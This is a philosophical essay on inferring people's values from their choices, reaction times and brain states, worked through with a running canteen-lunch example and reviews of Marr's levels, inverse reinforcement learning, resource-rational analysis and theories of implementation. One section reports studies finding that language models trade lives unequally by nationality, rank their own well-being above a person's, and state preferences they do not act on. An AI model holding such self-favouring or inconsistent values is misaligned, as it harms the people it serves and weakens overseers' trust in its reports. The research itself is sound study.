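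The woman can say that she likes curry, but speaking is also behaviour, so her policy already includes it. The minimizer's planner could make her say the opposite of the truth. Nobody would take this possibility seriously, because people usually mean what they say, but that is another normative assumption. An observer who accepts it can learn a great deal from what she says, including how she would feel about dishes the canteen has never served, and why. Her answers would still not be final, since people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

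Reaction times are also evidence of how strong a preference is, because people usually take longer to choose between things they like about equally. Suppose she takes 0.6 seconds to choose curry over cake and 0.9 seconds to choose it over salad. This suggests that her preference for curry over salad is weaker than her preference for curry over cake, even if she has never chosen salad over curry. It also counts against the fixed habit, which gives her no reason to hesitate more over one pair than another. But it doesn't count against the minimizer, whose scores are exactly as far apart as the maximizer's.

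What about looking inside? Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which means that they show their cards and the better hand takes the money. There are two explanations:

- She wants the money. She has worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably worse.
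- She wants Bob, and hopes to flatter him by letting him win. She has judged from his confidence that his hand is probably better.

In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Her algorithm could reveal which one she has. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is below a half, she wants Bob.

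This works only if we know which part of the algorithm represents her chance of winning. A brain has no labels like those a programmer can give to variables. If a neuroscientist found a circuit in the lunch chooser's brain that compares stored numbers and selects the largest, that would rule out the fixed habit. The numbers could still be degrees of liking in someone who seeks what she likes, or degrees of dislike in someone who seeks what she dislikes. Ku's criterion of instrumental rationality excludes the second description, but the criterion is the same kind of assumption that an observer in the canteen would have needed.

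Looking inside therefore removes some of the ambiguity, and the rest is about which description of her brain to choose. This is still useful, because the remaining descriptions have to fit her neural activity as well as her lunch choices.

### Preferences, rewards and reasons

An observer who knew a person's preferences exactly might still not know what produced them. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that inverse reinforcement learning elicits people's preferences, not the reward function that helped to generate them. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine only because she wants to avoid the flu, but an AI system might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding.

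On his account, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam, being well is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Getting vaccinated is then worth −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 to her, though it has no intrinsic value. If she learned she was already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her.

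His claim is a little too strong, because many of these methods do try to separate immediate reward from later consequences. But Skalse and colleagues' results explain why they can fail. Shaping and redistribution together could move all the reward from avoiding the flu to getting the vaccine, without changing anything Miriam does. If a pill then came out that prevented flu completely, a machine that had inferred she valued vaccination for its own sake would keep booking her injections.

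De Font-Reaulx thinks the links between values also make them easier to predict. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. This is a good argument for modelling reasons, but an observer has to infer the reasons too. Miriam, for example, might have wanted the vaccine because her employer required it.

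Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. A preference only ranks one option above another, whereas concepts such as helpfulness, beauty and health describe what is good about an option. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by several separate standards, then weighs the results against each other as far as possible, and then acts.

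The woman might judge a lamb curry by how filling it is, what it costs and whether eating it is wrong. Her scores of 3, 2 and 1 record the result of weighing these standards, but not the standards themselves. If the canteen introduced a lentil curry, someone who knew her standards could infer that she might like it better than anything else on the menu, but someone who knew only her scores could not.

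People also can't always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person might neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. They will still do one or the other, and an observer who fits a utility function to the choice will record a preference the person didn't have.

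This seems right about hard choices, but less so about routine ones, such as what to have for lunch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people often act from habit without going through the stages. Their proposal also makes the decision procedure relevant again, because whether someone weighed two values is a fact about how they decided, and the choice alone may not show it.

### Utilities fitted to language models

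Language models are convenient for comparing evidence from choices with evidence from internal workings, because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions and also record everything that happens inside it. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

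The researchers then fitted a utility function to each model's answers, treating the utility of each outcome as a bell curve instead of a single number. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 3 and 2 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

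Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it placed its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They concluded that value systems had emerged in the models they tested.

The coherence has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven of them, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. But it also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, so a model can apparently answer questions about its preferences very consistently without acting on the answers.

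Critics have also found that the preferences depend on circumstances. When one critic reworded the questions, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. A comment on *Frontier llm race sex exchange rates* quotes Mazeika as saying that the exchange rates come much closer to 1 if the models reason before answering. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with the deployment context. If each context has its own coherent ranking, high accuracy within one context doesn't show that the model has a single set of values.

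Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted preferences almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This is evidence that the models represent something like a ranking, but weaker evidence that the ranking guides what they do, since a probe can find information that a network never uses.

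As in the juice experiments, the internal evidence was not independent of the choices, because Mazeika and colleagues trained the probes on the models' choices. If a model's answers to these questions don't reflect what it pursues elsewhere, a probe trained on those answers will detect the wrong thing.

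## Whether a limit of the procedure can be told from a value

An observer can mistake a limit for a preference. When GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Alexander Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to GPT-4's training. It learned to predict text, and 30 presumably appears in text more often than 29. Someone who treated its answers as choices might instead conclude that it prefers the number 30.

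People's choices raise the same problem. If the lunch chooser takes salad when the canteen also has curry, she may prefer salad, or she may not have thought it worth checking whether there was curry. To tell which, an observer needs to know something about how she decides. So anyone describing her values at the computational level has to ask how far that level can be studied without the others.

### Two kinds of independence

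Churchland and colleagues thought that Marr's talk of independent levels conflated two claims. They accepted the first, the familiar theoretical point that the same algorithm can run on different machines. The second, which they thought was probably false, is that researchers can discover what problem a brain solves, and by what algorithm, without studying the brain.

Their main reason is that psychology and engineering leave far too many possible algorithms. Evolution also has to modify whatever is already there, so the brain's solution may look nothing like an engineer's. And animals need answers quickly enough to escape predators, so a rough solution is better for them than a perfect one that takes several minutes. Churchland and colleagues add that Marr's own theories owed a lot to neurobiology, despite what he recommended to others.

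The same distinction applies to values, and discovering them is the harder part of specifying them. A machine made of chips could pursue the woman's goals for lunch, but an engineer might not be able to discover those goals without studying how she chooses.

Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, doubts that researchers can get far at any single level. He imagines a scanner that records the state of every neuron at every moment. The recordings alone would not suggest how to treat depression or teach a class. But computational-level theories, like Anderson's, are too easy to revise when they fail. Love would start at the algorithmic level, between the other two, because researchers can use an algorithm to predict both behaviour and brain activity.

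His best example is how people learn to sort things into categories. They might compare a new item with an abstract average of each category, called a prototype, or with particular examples they remember. Both theories fitted people's choices in a classic experiment extremely well, and psychologists argued about them for decades. In 2013 Mack, Preston and Love compared changes in each model's internal state with changes in people's brain activity during the task. The brain activity matched the theory of remembered examples better.

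An observer could try the same method on procedures A and B, which predict the same lunches but different events in the woman's head. The method assumes that a good algorithm's states will correspond in some detectable way to states of the brain. Love thinks this assumption adds little to the claim that the mind depends on the brain, but it is stronger, because the mind could depend on details that no scanner picks up.

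### Pillow against Lengyel

Jonathan Pillow and Máté Lengyel debated whether Marr's scheme is useful at a symposium in 2019, and published their arguments in 2024. Pillow, who had taught the scheme for years before he turned against it, has three complaints.

First, Pillow thinks Marr's framework favours the computational level. Starting there has worked for fairly simple problems, such as how animals locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. It has worked much less well for object recognition, where Marr's own proposals lost out to networks that learn from large amounts of data. Pillow also lists discoveries that nobody had predicted by thinking about the problem, such as grid cells, which are neurons involved in navigation.

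Second, the levels are easy to separate in digital computers but not in brains. A programmer can state the problem of sorting a list and choose one of several sorting algorithms without designing the chip. In a brain, the connections between neurons may determine the computation, in which case there is no separate program to study.

Third, the three levels divide research arbitrarily. Pillow gives the example of recurrent neural networks, in which a unit's activity can affect its own later activity. Researchers could place these networks at any of Marr's levels, depending on how they frame the question, and he has found arguments about the right level unproductive. He prefers to distinguish descriptive models, which capture patterns in data, from normative ones, which show how to do best by some standard.

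The first complaint should worry anyone who wants to begin by stating what a person's choices are for. It may be possible to state this for a choice of lunch, but nobody has managed to do it for a whole life, just as nobody has managed to write down the problem that object recognition solves.

In *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, Lengyel (2024) explains that he still finds the scheme valuable nearly 40 years on. Mueller and Palmer, in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, describe Lengyel's position as pluralistic and building on Marr's original insight. Bechtel and Shagrir's defence addresses Pillow's second complaint fairly directly. On their account, each level addresses a question that the others don't, but the answers constrain one another. For example, the available components may rule out an algorithm, and researchers can use a known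 algorithm to work out which features of the environment to look for.

This seems right, and it means the levels can be useful without being independent. "What does she want?" and "How does she choose?" remain different questions, even if an observer has to work on both at once. Pillow would also keep the scheme, but stop treating it as the default.

Alexander Ku and colleagues note that artificial neural networks blur the line between Marr's lower two levels, algorithm and implementation. Anyone can learn the school method of addition without knowing whether a cash register contains wheels or transistors. But a trained network's procedure exists only as billions of connection strengths that nobody designed individually, so researchers have to take the network apart to find it. The same network can run on different chips, so the two levels remain separable in theory, but the claim that researchers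 can discover the procedure without studying its implementation looks even weaker.

### The price of checking

Suppose the woman has picked up a salad, worth 2 to her, when it occurs to her that the far counter might still have curry, worth 3. Checking has a 0.3 chance of gaining her 1, so it would gain her 0.3 on average. If avoiding the walk and the bother is worth 0.5 to her, she does better to eat the salad. An observer who ignores the walk and the bother will conclude that she prefers salad to curry.

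Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, turned this sort of reasoning into a method called **resource-rational analysis**. It has four steps:

1. State the problem and its ideal solution, ignoring any limits on the solver.
2. Specify the basic operations that the mind can perform and what each one costs.
3. Find the algorithm that makes the best trade-off between good results and low costs.
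4. Compare its predictions with what people do, and revise the assumptions if they don't match.

The third step looks for the procedure *h* with the highest value of

$$E[u(\text{result of } h)] - E[\text{cost of } h]$$

For the woman, checking scores 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.8, and stopping scores 2.

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies the method to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. Someone who wants to win at least $5 may accept the second of seven gambles without looking at the remaining five, because its lowest payoff is $5.50. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have mostly done the calculation for people and left them with simple rules that work, so people don't usually do it themselves.

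Limits can also produce what looks like a mild preference. Griffiths and colleagues describe an analysis of choosers who decide by imagining possible outcomes, each of which takes some effort to imagine. Suppose the canteen has two queues, and the left one is faster on 70% of days. If the woman imagines one day and joins the queue that was faster on that day, she will join the left queue 70% of the time and end up in the faster queue on 58% of days. If she imagines three days and goes with the majority, she will join the left queue 78% of the time and be in the faster queue on 61% of days. The extra three percentage points may not be worth the effort of imagining two more days. In the analysis, the best number of outcomes to imagine was close to one for a wide range of realistic levels of effort.

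She wants to be served quickly and doesn't care whether she queues on the left or the right. If thinking took no effort, she would join the left queue every day. An observer who fitted the exponential choice formula to a 70–30 split would instead report that she likes the left queue somewhat more than the right.

Researchers disagree about whether this approach keeps the computational and algorithmic levels separate. Pillow cites it as evidence that they are not, because it brings approximations and limits into theories that were supposed to be about the problem alone. Alexander Ku and colleagues, including Griffiths, also describe the boundary as increasingly blurred. But the 2015 article explicitly rejects blurring. It leaves limits out of the computational level and adds new levels between the two, each with a more realistic account of the mind's resources. Lieder and Griffiths instead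 count the mind's own structure as part of the environment it adapts to, and quote Simon's remark that the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism".

The 2015 version is more useful for a value specification, because a machine's limits differ from hers. If a machine can look up the canteen's stock without effort, it should look, and bring her curry on the 30% of days when there is some. That is worth 2.3 to her on average. A machine that treated her limits as part of her goals would bring her salad every day.

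Removing the 0.5 penalty is safe only if it reflects a limit of her procedure and not something she values. Perhaps part of it is that she doesn't want to fuss over lunch. If so, a machine that tracks the curry for her and reports back each day would create the fuss she was trying to avoid.

### Problems that are too big

Some problems would take longer to solve exactly than any brain has. Iris van Rooij argued in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) that this should constrain theories at the computational level. If a theory implies that the brain solves such a problem exactly, the theory is wrong.

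*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a salad bar that has 30 ingredients, where how good a salad tastes depends on the combination. There are 2³⁰ − 1 possible salads, or about 1.07 billion. Someone who imagined one salad per second would need 34 years to get through them all. At a billion salads per second, 30 ingredients would take about a second, but 60 would take more than 36 years.

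A much faster method is to go along the bar once and take everything that tastes good by itself. This needs only 30 steps, but it can put sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple. If the woman makes her salad this way, an observer might conclude that she likes the two together, when she never considered the pair.

Stenseke argues that ethics has the same structure. He examines problems from consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, deontology, which judges them by rules and duties, and virtue ethics, which emphasizes good character. He finds that most of these problems are intractable, meaning that the work needed to solve them grows explosively with their size, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. On this view, neither she nor a machine could exactly follow the instruction "do whatever she would choose if she had considered everything."

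This tells us quite a lot about what she values if her values are the function that her brain computes. That function has to be tractable, so it will include the tomatoes and pineapple, and her shortcuts will count as part of what she cares about. If her values are what she is aiming at, tractability matters much less. A chess player can want to win without being able to calculate perfect play. The intractability results are also about worst cases and exact answers, so if only a few pairs of ingredients clash, and she knows which, she can still make an excellent salad in a minute.

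### Telling a cost from a preference

Observers can often get better evidence than a single lunch provides. Let *g* be how much more the woman likes curry than salad, *c* how much she dislikes checking, and *p* the chance that there is curry. She checks if *pg* is greater than *c*. If she doesn't check when *p* = 0.3, an observer learns only that 0.3*g* is no more than *c*. That is true if she prefers curry, with *g* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, but also if she prefers salad, which makes *g* negative.

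Changing the situation helps distinguish a limit of the procedure from a value. The canteen could put the curry next to the salad, where she can see it, or announce that the far counter is more likely to have curry.

| Explanation | 30% chance at the far counter | 60% chance at the far counter | Curry next to the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers curry by 1, and checking costs 0.5 | Keeps the salad | Goes to check | Takes curry |
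| She prefers salad | Keeps the salad | Keeps the salad | Takes salad |
| She prefers curry but never checks | Keeps the salad | Keeps the salad | Takes curry |

If she starts to check once the chance passes 50%, the effort of checking must matter to her half as much as the gap between the dishes, but the observer still doesn't know the size of either. Worse, a woman who never checks behaves just like one who finds checking very hard, so an observer could describe a blind habit as a sensible way to avoid the effort.

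Lieder and Griffiths recognize that a researcher who invents limits to fit the data can make irrational behaviour look like the best anyone could do. They recommend measuring people's limits separately, for example with tests of working memory, and judging a model by whether it predicts behaviour it wasn't designed to explain. They admit that such measurements are still difficult.

Love also objects that people fall short of the ideal for many reasons besides limited capacity. They differ in how they approach a problem as well as in how much they can hold in mind, and on some tasks extra capacity makes people do worse. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* makes a similar objection to theories that treat the brain as a statistical reasoner. It accuses their defenders of shifting between Marr's levels so that no evidence can count against the theories. Someone could easily do the same with values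 by treating every lamb curry the woman eats as a lapse of attention, so that nothing she ate could be evidence that she doesn't mind eating lamb.

### Learning from people's mistakes

An observer can build limits and biases into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, does this for simulated agents that walk around a small grid of streets and choose where to eat. The options include two branches of a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café. An agent can have false beliefs, for instance about whether a restaurant is open. It can also be a **hyperbolic discounter**, whose impatience rises steeply as a reward gets close.

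For example, suppose the woman's lunch options have different scores than usual. Cake brings her 6 when she eats it and −5 one step later, when it makes her sluggish. Salad brings her nothing at first and 5 one step later. She divides each amount by 1 plus the number of steps until it arrives. A cake stall is two steps from her desk, and the canteen is one step beyond it.

| Where she is | Cake | Salad |
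|---|---|---|
| At her desk | 6/3 − 5/4 = 0.75 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| At the cake stall | 6/1 − 5/2 = 3.50 | 5/3 = 1.67 |

She sets out for the salad but buys the cake. If she can predict this, she might take the back stairs, which add a step but avoid the stall. From her desk, salad by that route is worth 5/6, or about 0.83, still more than the 0.75 she expects if she walks past the stall and gives in.

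An observer who assumes that she always does roughly what is best for her will infer from her buying cake that she prefers it. Evans and colleagues' model instead inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together, so it could explain a stop at the doughnut shop as a temptation on the way to the café. They also showed the same kinds of choices to human participants, who often explained them by systematic mistakes, as the model did. Her taking the back stairs is especially informative, because someone who simply liked cake best would have no reason to avoid the stall.

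This approach relies on the researcher having listed the right biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to avoid listing biases by having a neural network learn how a simulated person plans. Learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. The method also needed either some tasks with known rewards or an assumption that the person was close to rational, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate planners from rewards.

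Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021) that when an observer tries to infer a person's rewards, treating a systematic bias as random error can be worse than not learning from the person. But if the observer models the bias correctly, a biased person can reveal more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one.

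*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), by Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas, is closer to the problem of the far counter. Their model estimates both what an agent wants and how much thinking it does. In human chess games, the estimated amount of thinking correlated with the players' skill, which suggests it measured something real. Chess is a favourable case, though, because the players' goal is already known.

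### Are impatience and habit mistakes?

Evans and colleagues put the woman's impatience in the planner, so it counts as a defect in how she pursues her values. Someone else could put it in the reward function and say that cake is worth more to her when it is in front of her. Both descriptions predict that she buys the cake.

Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether impatience is an error. Frank Ramsey, in his 1928 theory of saving, called it ethically indefensible to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones, and blamed a weak imagination. David Hume had held that preferring a lesser good to a greater one is not contrary to reason. On Ramsey's view, a machine that helped the woman past the cake stall would be correcting an error, while on Hume's it would need some other justification, such as her having asked for help.

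Impatience need not lead to changes of mind. Suppose she halved the value of everything for each step of delay. At her desk, cake would be worth 0.88 and salad 0.31, and at the stall they would be worth 3.50 and 1.25. Both values quadruple, so she prefers the cake all along, goes straight to it and does not need the back stairs. It is hard to say what mistake she is making, unless Ramsey is right that any impatience is a mistake.

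The hyperbolic discounter does disagree with herself, and at least one of her rankings must be wrong if both are attempts to judge the same thing. She sometimes acts to protect the ranking she makes at her desk, which is a reason to trust it, but she may forget there how good the cake is. Lieder and Griffiths list hyperbolic discounting among the biases that limited resources might explain. If she finds distant outcomes harder to imagine accurately, for example, it may make sense for her to give them less weight. Her impatience would then be a reasonable way to cope with a limit, and would be little evidence of whether she cares less about the afternoon.

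Habits raise a similar question. A habit saves thought, so the woman may do well to have curry every day without considering the alternatives, even if she would sometimes enjoy something else more. Saving thought explains the habit as a limit of her procedure, but it doesn't explain why she might be upset if somebody made her break it. She also sees her friend at the counter when she queues for curry, and after ten years she may value the habit for its own sake.

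The natural test is to remove the limit and see whether the choice changes. An observer could give her more time, better information and a shorter walk. If she then takes the curry and is glad of it, the salad was probably a compromise. But Love cites several studies in which people who deliberated more made worse decisions, and Alexander Ku and colleagues describe tasks, such as recognizing faces, on which reasoning in words makes both people and AI models perform worse. So if the woman spends twenty minutes writing out the case for each dish and then chooses the salad, she may have worked out what she wanted or persuaded herself to choose something else.

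## Who decides which description of a brain counts

A complete record of the woman's neural activity during those twenty minutes might fit both accounts. Somebody would still have to translate the record into wants, reasons and excuses, and more than one translation might work. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle went much further, arguing that almost any object can be described as running almost any program, which would make such descriptions trivial.

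### A rock that wants curry

Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam considers a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same state twice. To match a program that alternates between two states, A and B, Putnam labels the rock's states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the others "B". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program requires. Searle similarly claimed that his wall could count as running WordStar, a word processor.

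If this were right, a rock could have the lunch chooser's preferences, and the facts about her brain would put no limit on what she values.

Chalmers answers that a description has to fit what a system *would* do as well as what it did. In the woman's two-cell brain, fresh curry makes her want curry, burnt curry makes her want salad, and she stays as she was if she smells nothing. Suppose a rock by the canteen door warms by a tenth of a degree every minute.

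| Time | What she wants | What she then smells | Rock's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Curry | Burnt curry | 15.0 °C |
| 12:01 | Salad | Fresh curry | 15.1 °C |
| 12:02 | Curry | Nothing | 15.2 °C |
| 12:03 | Curry | Nothing | 15.3 °C |

If we label 15.1 °C "wants salad" and the other temperatures "wants curry", the rock matches her perfectly. But if the smell at 12:00 had been fresh curry, she would have gone on wanting curry, while the rock would still have reached 15.1 °C a minute later. The labels fit one run of her decision algorithm but fail on others, so the rock does not implement the algorithm. Ku's mapping condition also requires a match beyond a single run, which is why it had to hold for all twelve combinations of brain state and smell.

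Chalmers found that some odd systems still pass. Anything that records all its inputs and has a dial that stays where it is set runs every simple program that would produce its behaviour. So if the woman used procedure B, which stores rules for pairs of dishes, and carried a video camera and a dial, she would also count as using procedure A, which stores scores.

His remedy is to describe programs whose states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program requires in every combination of their states. In procedure A, lowering the curry score from 3 to 0 puts curry below both salad and cake. In procedure B, changing one rule reverses only one comparison, so nothing in that brain corresponds to the curry score, even with the camera. A few false cases remain possible in principle, but a three-part system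 that passed in this way would have to grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger within 100 steps.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system goes through the states of a program on one particular run. This may matter for consciousness, if experience depends only on what actually happens in the brain. It matters much less for preferences. Someone who prefers curry to salad is disposed to take curry if it were offered, even on days when the canteen doesn't serve any, and a match with a single run doesn't establish any dispositions.

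### The descriptions that survive

Chalmers holds that whether a description fits a brain is an objective matter, but that many descriptions fit. He expects a brain to run many programs at once, which differ in the part of the brain they cover and in their level of detail, and he accepts that our choice among them may depend on our purposes.

If the woman uses procedure A, for example, at least three descriptions of her brain are true. The first maps each menu to a dish. The second contains three scores and a step that compares them. The third contains every neuron involved. All three hold for menus she has never seen, unlike the labels on the rock. But an engineer looking for her values would find only a ranking in the first, a ranking with gaps of definite sizes in the second, and nothing that is obviously a value in the third.

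Some rival descriptions are equally detailed. The maximizer and the minimizer, for example, can share a circuit and differ only in how we label its numbers. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to run different complex programs at once. If running the right program were enough to have a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts something similar for a powerful computer that runs two AI programs, and suggests attributing each mind to the computer together with a program. An engineer might likewise have to attribute values to a brain together with a description of it.

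### A better explanation for whom?

Ku's proposal has to choose one description, and a commenter on Ku's 2021 talk questioned whether facts about the brain could determine which one. The commenter suggested thinking of preferences as parts of *our model* of a person, rather than as things inside the person that a machine could read. Brains carry information about values, but on this view the values themselves are part of an account we use to understand people.

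Ku took this as a worry that only microscopic physical states are real, but did not share it. Physical states that play the right role count as beliefs and desires, so beliefs and desires are real too.

The commenter then asked what "the right role" covers, since people's desires are mostly about the world outside their heads. As an example, the commenter said that nobody can tell a thermostat's goal without knowing whether its switch runs a heater or a cooler. Two identical thermostats in one room would work together if both ran coolers, but against each other if one ran a heater and the other a cooler.

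The commenter thought that people are similar. An AI system might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states if the first human it met had a brain wired for constant pleasure. If it first met humans in the environment where they evolved, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies, even though the brains would be basically the same in both cases.

Ku replied that a system can refer to something beyond its own sensory states only by reasoning about causes, which the thermostat does not do. On this account, the thermostat's state could at most be about the bend in its spring, so it has no goal for the room that anyone could find by examining its wiring.

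The woman, by contrast, wants whatever dish causes the smell of curry. Suppose the canteen installs a machine that sprays the scent. If she wanted only the smell, she could stand next to the machine and be satisfied. Instead she looks for the food, finds none and leaves. Ku treats the content of a want like this as a function that gives, for each way the world might be, the thing it refers to there. The function picks out the curry if a pot of curry causes the smell, and nothing if a machine does. The function can be in her head even though the curry is not.

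This answers the thermostat case fairly well. It implies that a machine could learn from her brain what would satisfy her, and then look for it. It also implies that the AI system in the commenter's example made an avoidable mistake, since it looked at what people's surroundings gave them and ignored what they would have wanted elsewhere.

But when Ku says that one content is a better explanation than another, the commenter asks, "better explanation for whom?" Imagine a being that knows the position of every particle in the woman's brain and can calculate what each will do. It could predict better than any psychologist which button she will press, without needing to mention what she wants.

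Dennett's Martians had the same powers, and he held that they would miss a real pattern in the stockbroker's behavior. The commenter can agree that the pattern is real, but a being with no use for it has no reason of its own to prefer one statement of it to another. Ku's program is very close to such a being, because Ku assumes a complete causal model and unlimited computation. It looks for a short description of the brain only because Ku wrote it that way. The commenter would have instructed it to model people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire.

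Ku seems right that wants can be real whether or not a predictor needs them, and Chalmers's requirement makes this fairly precise. But several descriptions of the same brain are true, so the commenter's question still needs an answer.

### Three ways to choose

Ku's rule is to choose the description that best compresses the brain's workings, with some allowance for charity, which favours descriptions that make the person reasonably rational. A ranking is shorter than procedure B's list of rules, so compression favours describing the woman by a ranking even if her brain stores the rules. Charity also favours the ranking, because a ranking can't contain circular preferences. Using the ranking would be harmless in a machine that ordered her lunch, but it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know how damage to her brain would affect her choices. Ku also requires the description to explain as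 much as possible, which favours the rules. The result depends on the weight given to each criterion, which the programmer has to set.

The commenter would use the person's own standards. The woman would probably say that she likes curry best and doesn't care whether her brain stores scores or rules, so procedures A and B would again count as the same. She might care more about the covered plate, which is equally likely to hold curry or cake. If her brain contains scores that she never uses for gambles, she could accept the gaps between them as a measure of how much she likes each dish, or dismiss them as a quirk of how her brain stores information.

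This rule is attractive because nobody else decides what she wants. However, a machine would have to interpret her before it knew her standards for interpretation. Suppose it starts by treating her as someone driven by appetite, and finds that by her standards a want is whatever she would most often reach for. Applying that standard confirms that appetite drives her. If it starts by treating her as someone who acts on reasons, it may find that by her standards a want is whatever she could defend, and applying that standard confirms that she acts on reasons. Ku hopes for a theory that could correct itself and would end up right as long as it started out adequate. In this example both starting points survive correction, so somebody has to judge which of them was adequate.

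The remaining rule is to let the scientist's interests decide. Churchland and colleagues take this view of what makes something a computer, and they compare the word "computer" with "weed". Baby's breath is a flower to one gardener and a weed to another, and no experiment could show which gardener is right. Two pieces of wood that slide past each other become a computer when somebody reads them as a slide rule. A sieve could also be a computer because it sorts things, though it is hard to see why anyone would be interested in its algorithm.

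They add that a thing's physical properties must support the interpretation, and that researchers have to discover by experiment what a part of the brain computes. So scientists can choose among the descriptions that fit according to their interests, but their interests don't make a false description true. A canteen manager who wants to know how much curry to cook can use a ranking whichever procedure the woman follows. But a neuroscientist who wants to know what a small injury would do to the woman's choices has to find out whether she uses A or B.

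Letting an investigator's interests decide which description of a brain counts is sensible for research but worrying for a value specification. The owner of the cake stall might prefer a description in which the woman wants every cake she buys and her detour by the back stairs is a mistake. A gardener can decide alone whether a plant is a weed, but the woman will have to live with what a machine does for her, and she can object to the description it uses.

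### Formal tests for goals

Perhaps a measurement could replace some of these choices. Several researchers have tried to turn Dennett's intentional stance into a test of when it makes sense to describe something in terms of goals.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. One treats the system as a "device" that reacts to each input in a fixed way, and the other treats it as an "agent" that pursues a goal. Both allow for some errors. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities as the system moves.

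They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation made its moves about 940 times as likely as the device explanation did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation did better by a factor of more than 200 million. On a third path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Here the agent explanation did much better than the device explanation if it allowed for changes of goal, and worse if it didn't. By the same reasoning, the smoker who asks for his cigarettes back in the evening could look purposeful to one observer and mechanical to another.

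The thermostat is a borderline case for them, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The lunch chooser is also borderline when there are only three dishes, because only four menus offer a choice, and a list of four reactions is hardly longer than a ranking. With ten dishes there are 1,013 such menus, so the ranking is much shorter than the list.

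Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (*Discovering Agents*, 2022) object that this kind of test is based only on what a system actually does. By such a test, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would seem to have the goal of stopping the water. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. The rock does not qualify, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

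Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Trying to go right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and trying to go left with a probability of 0.3. If the mouse wants cheese and learns that somebody has moved it so that it is usually on the left, the mouse will go left. A thermostat fails the test because it would behave the same way if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent.

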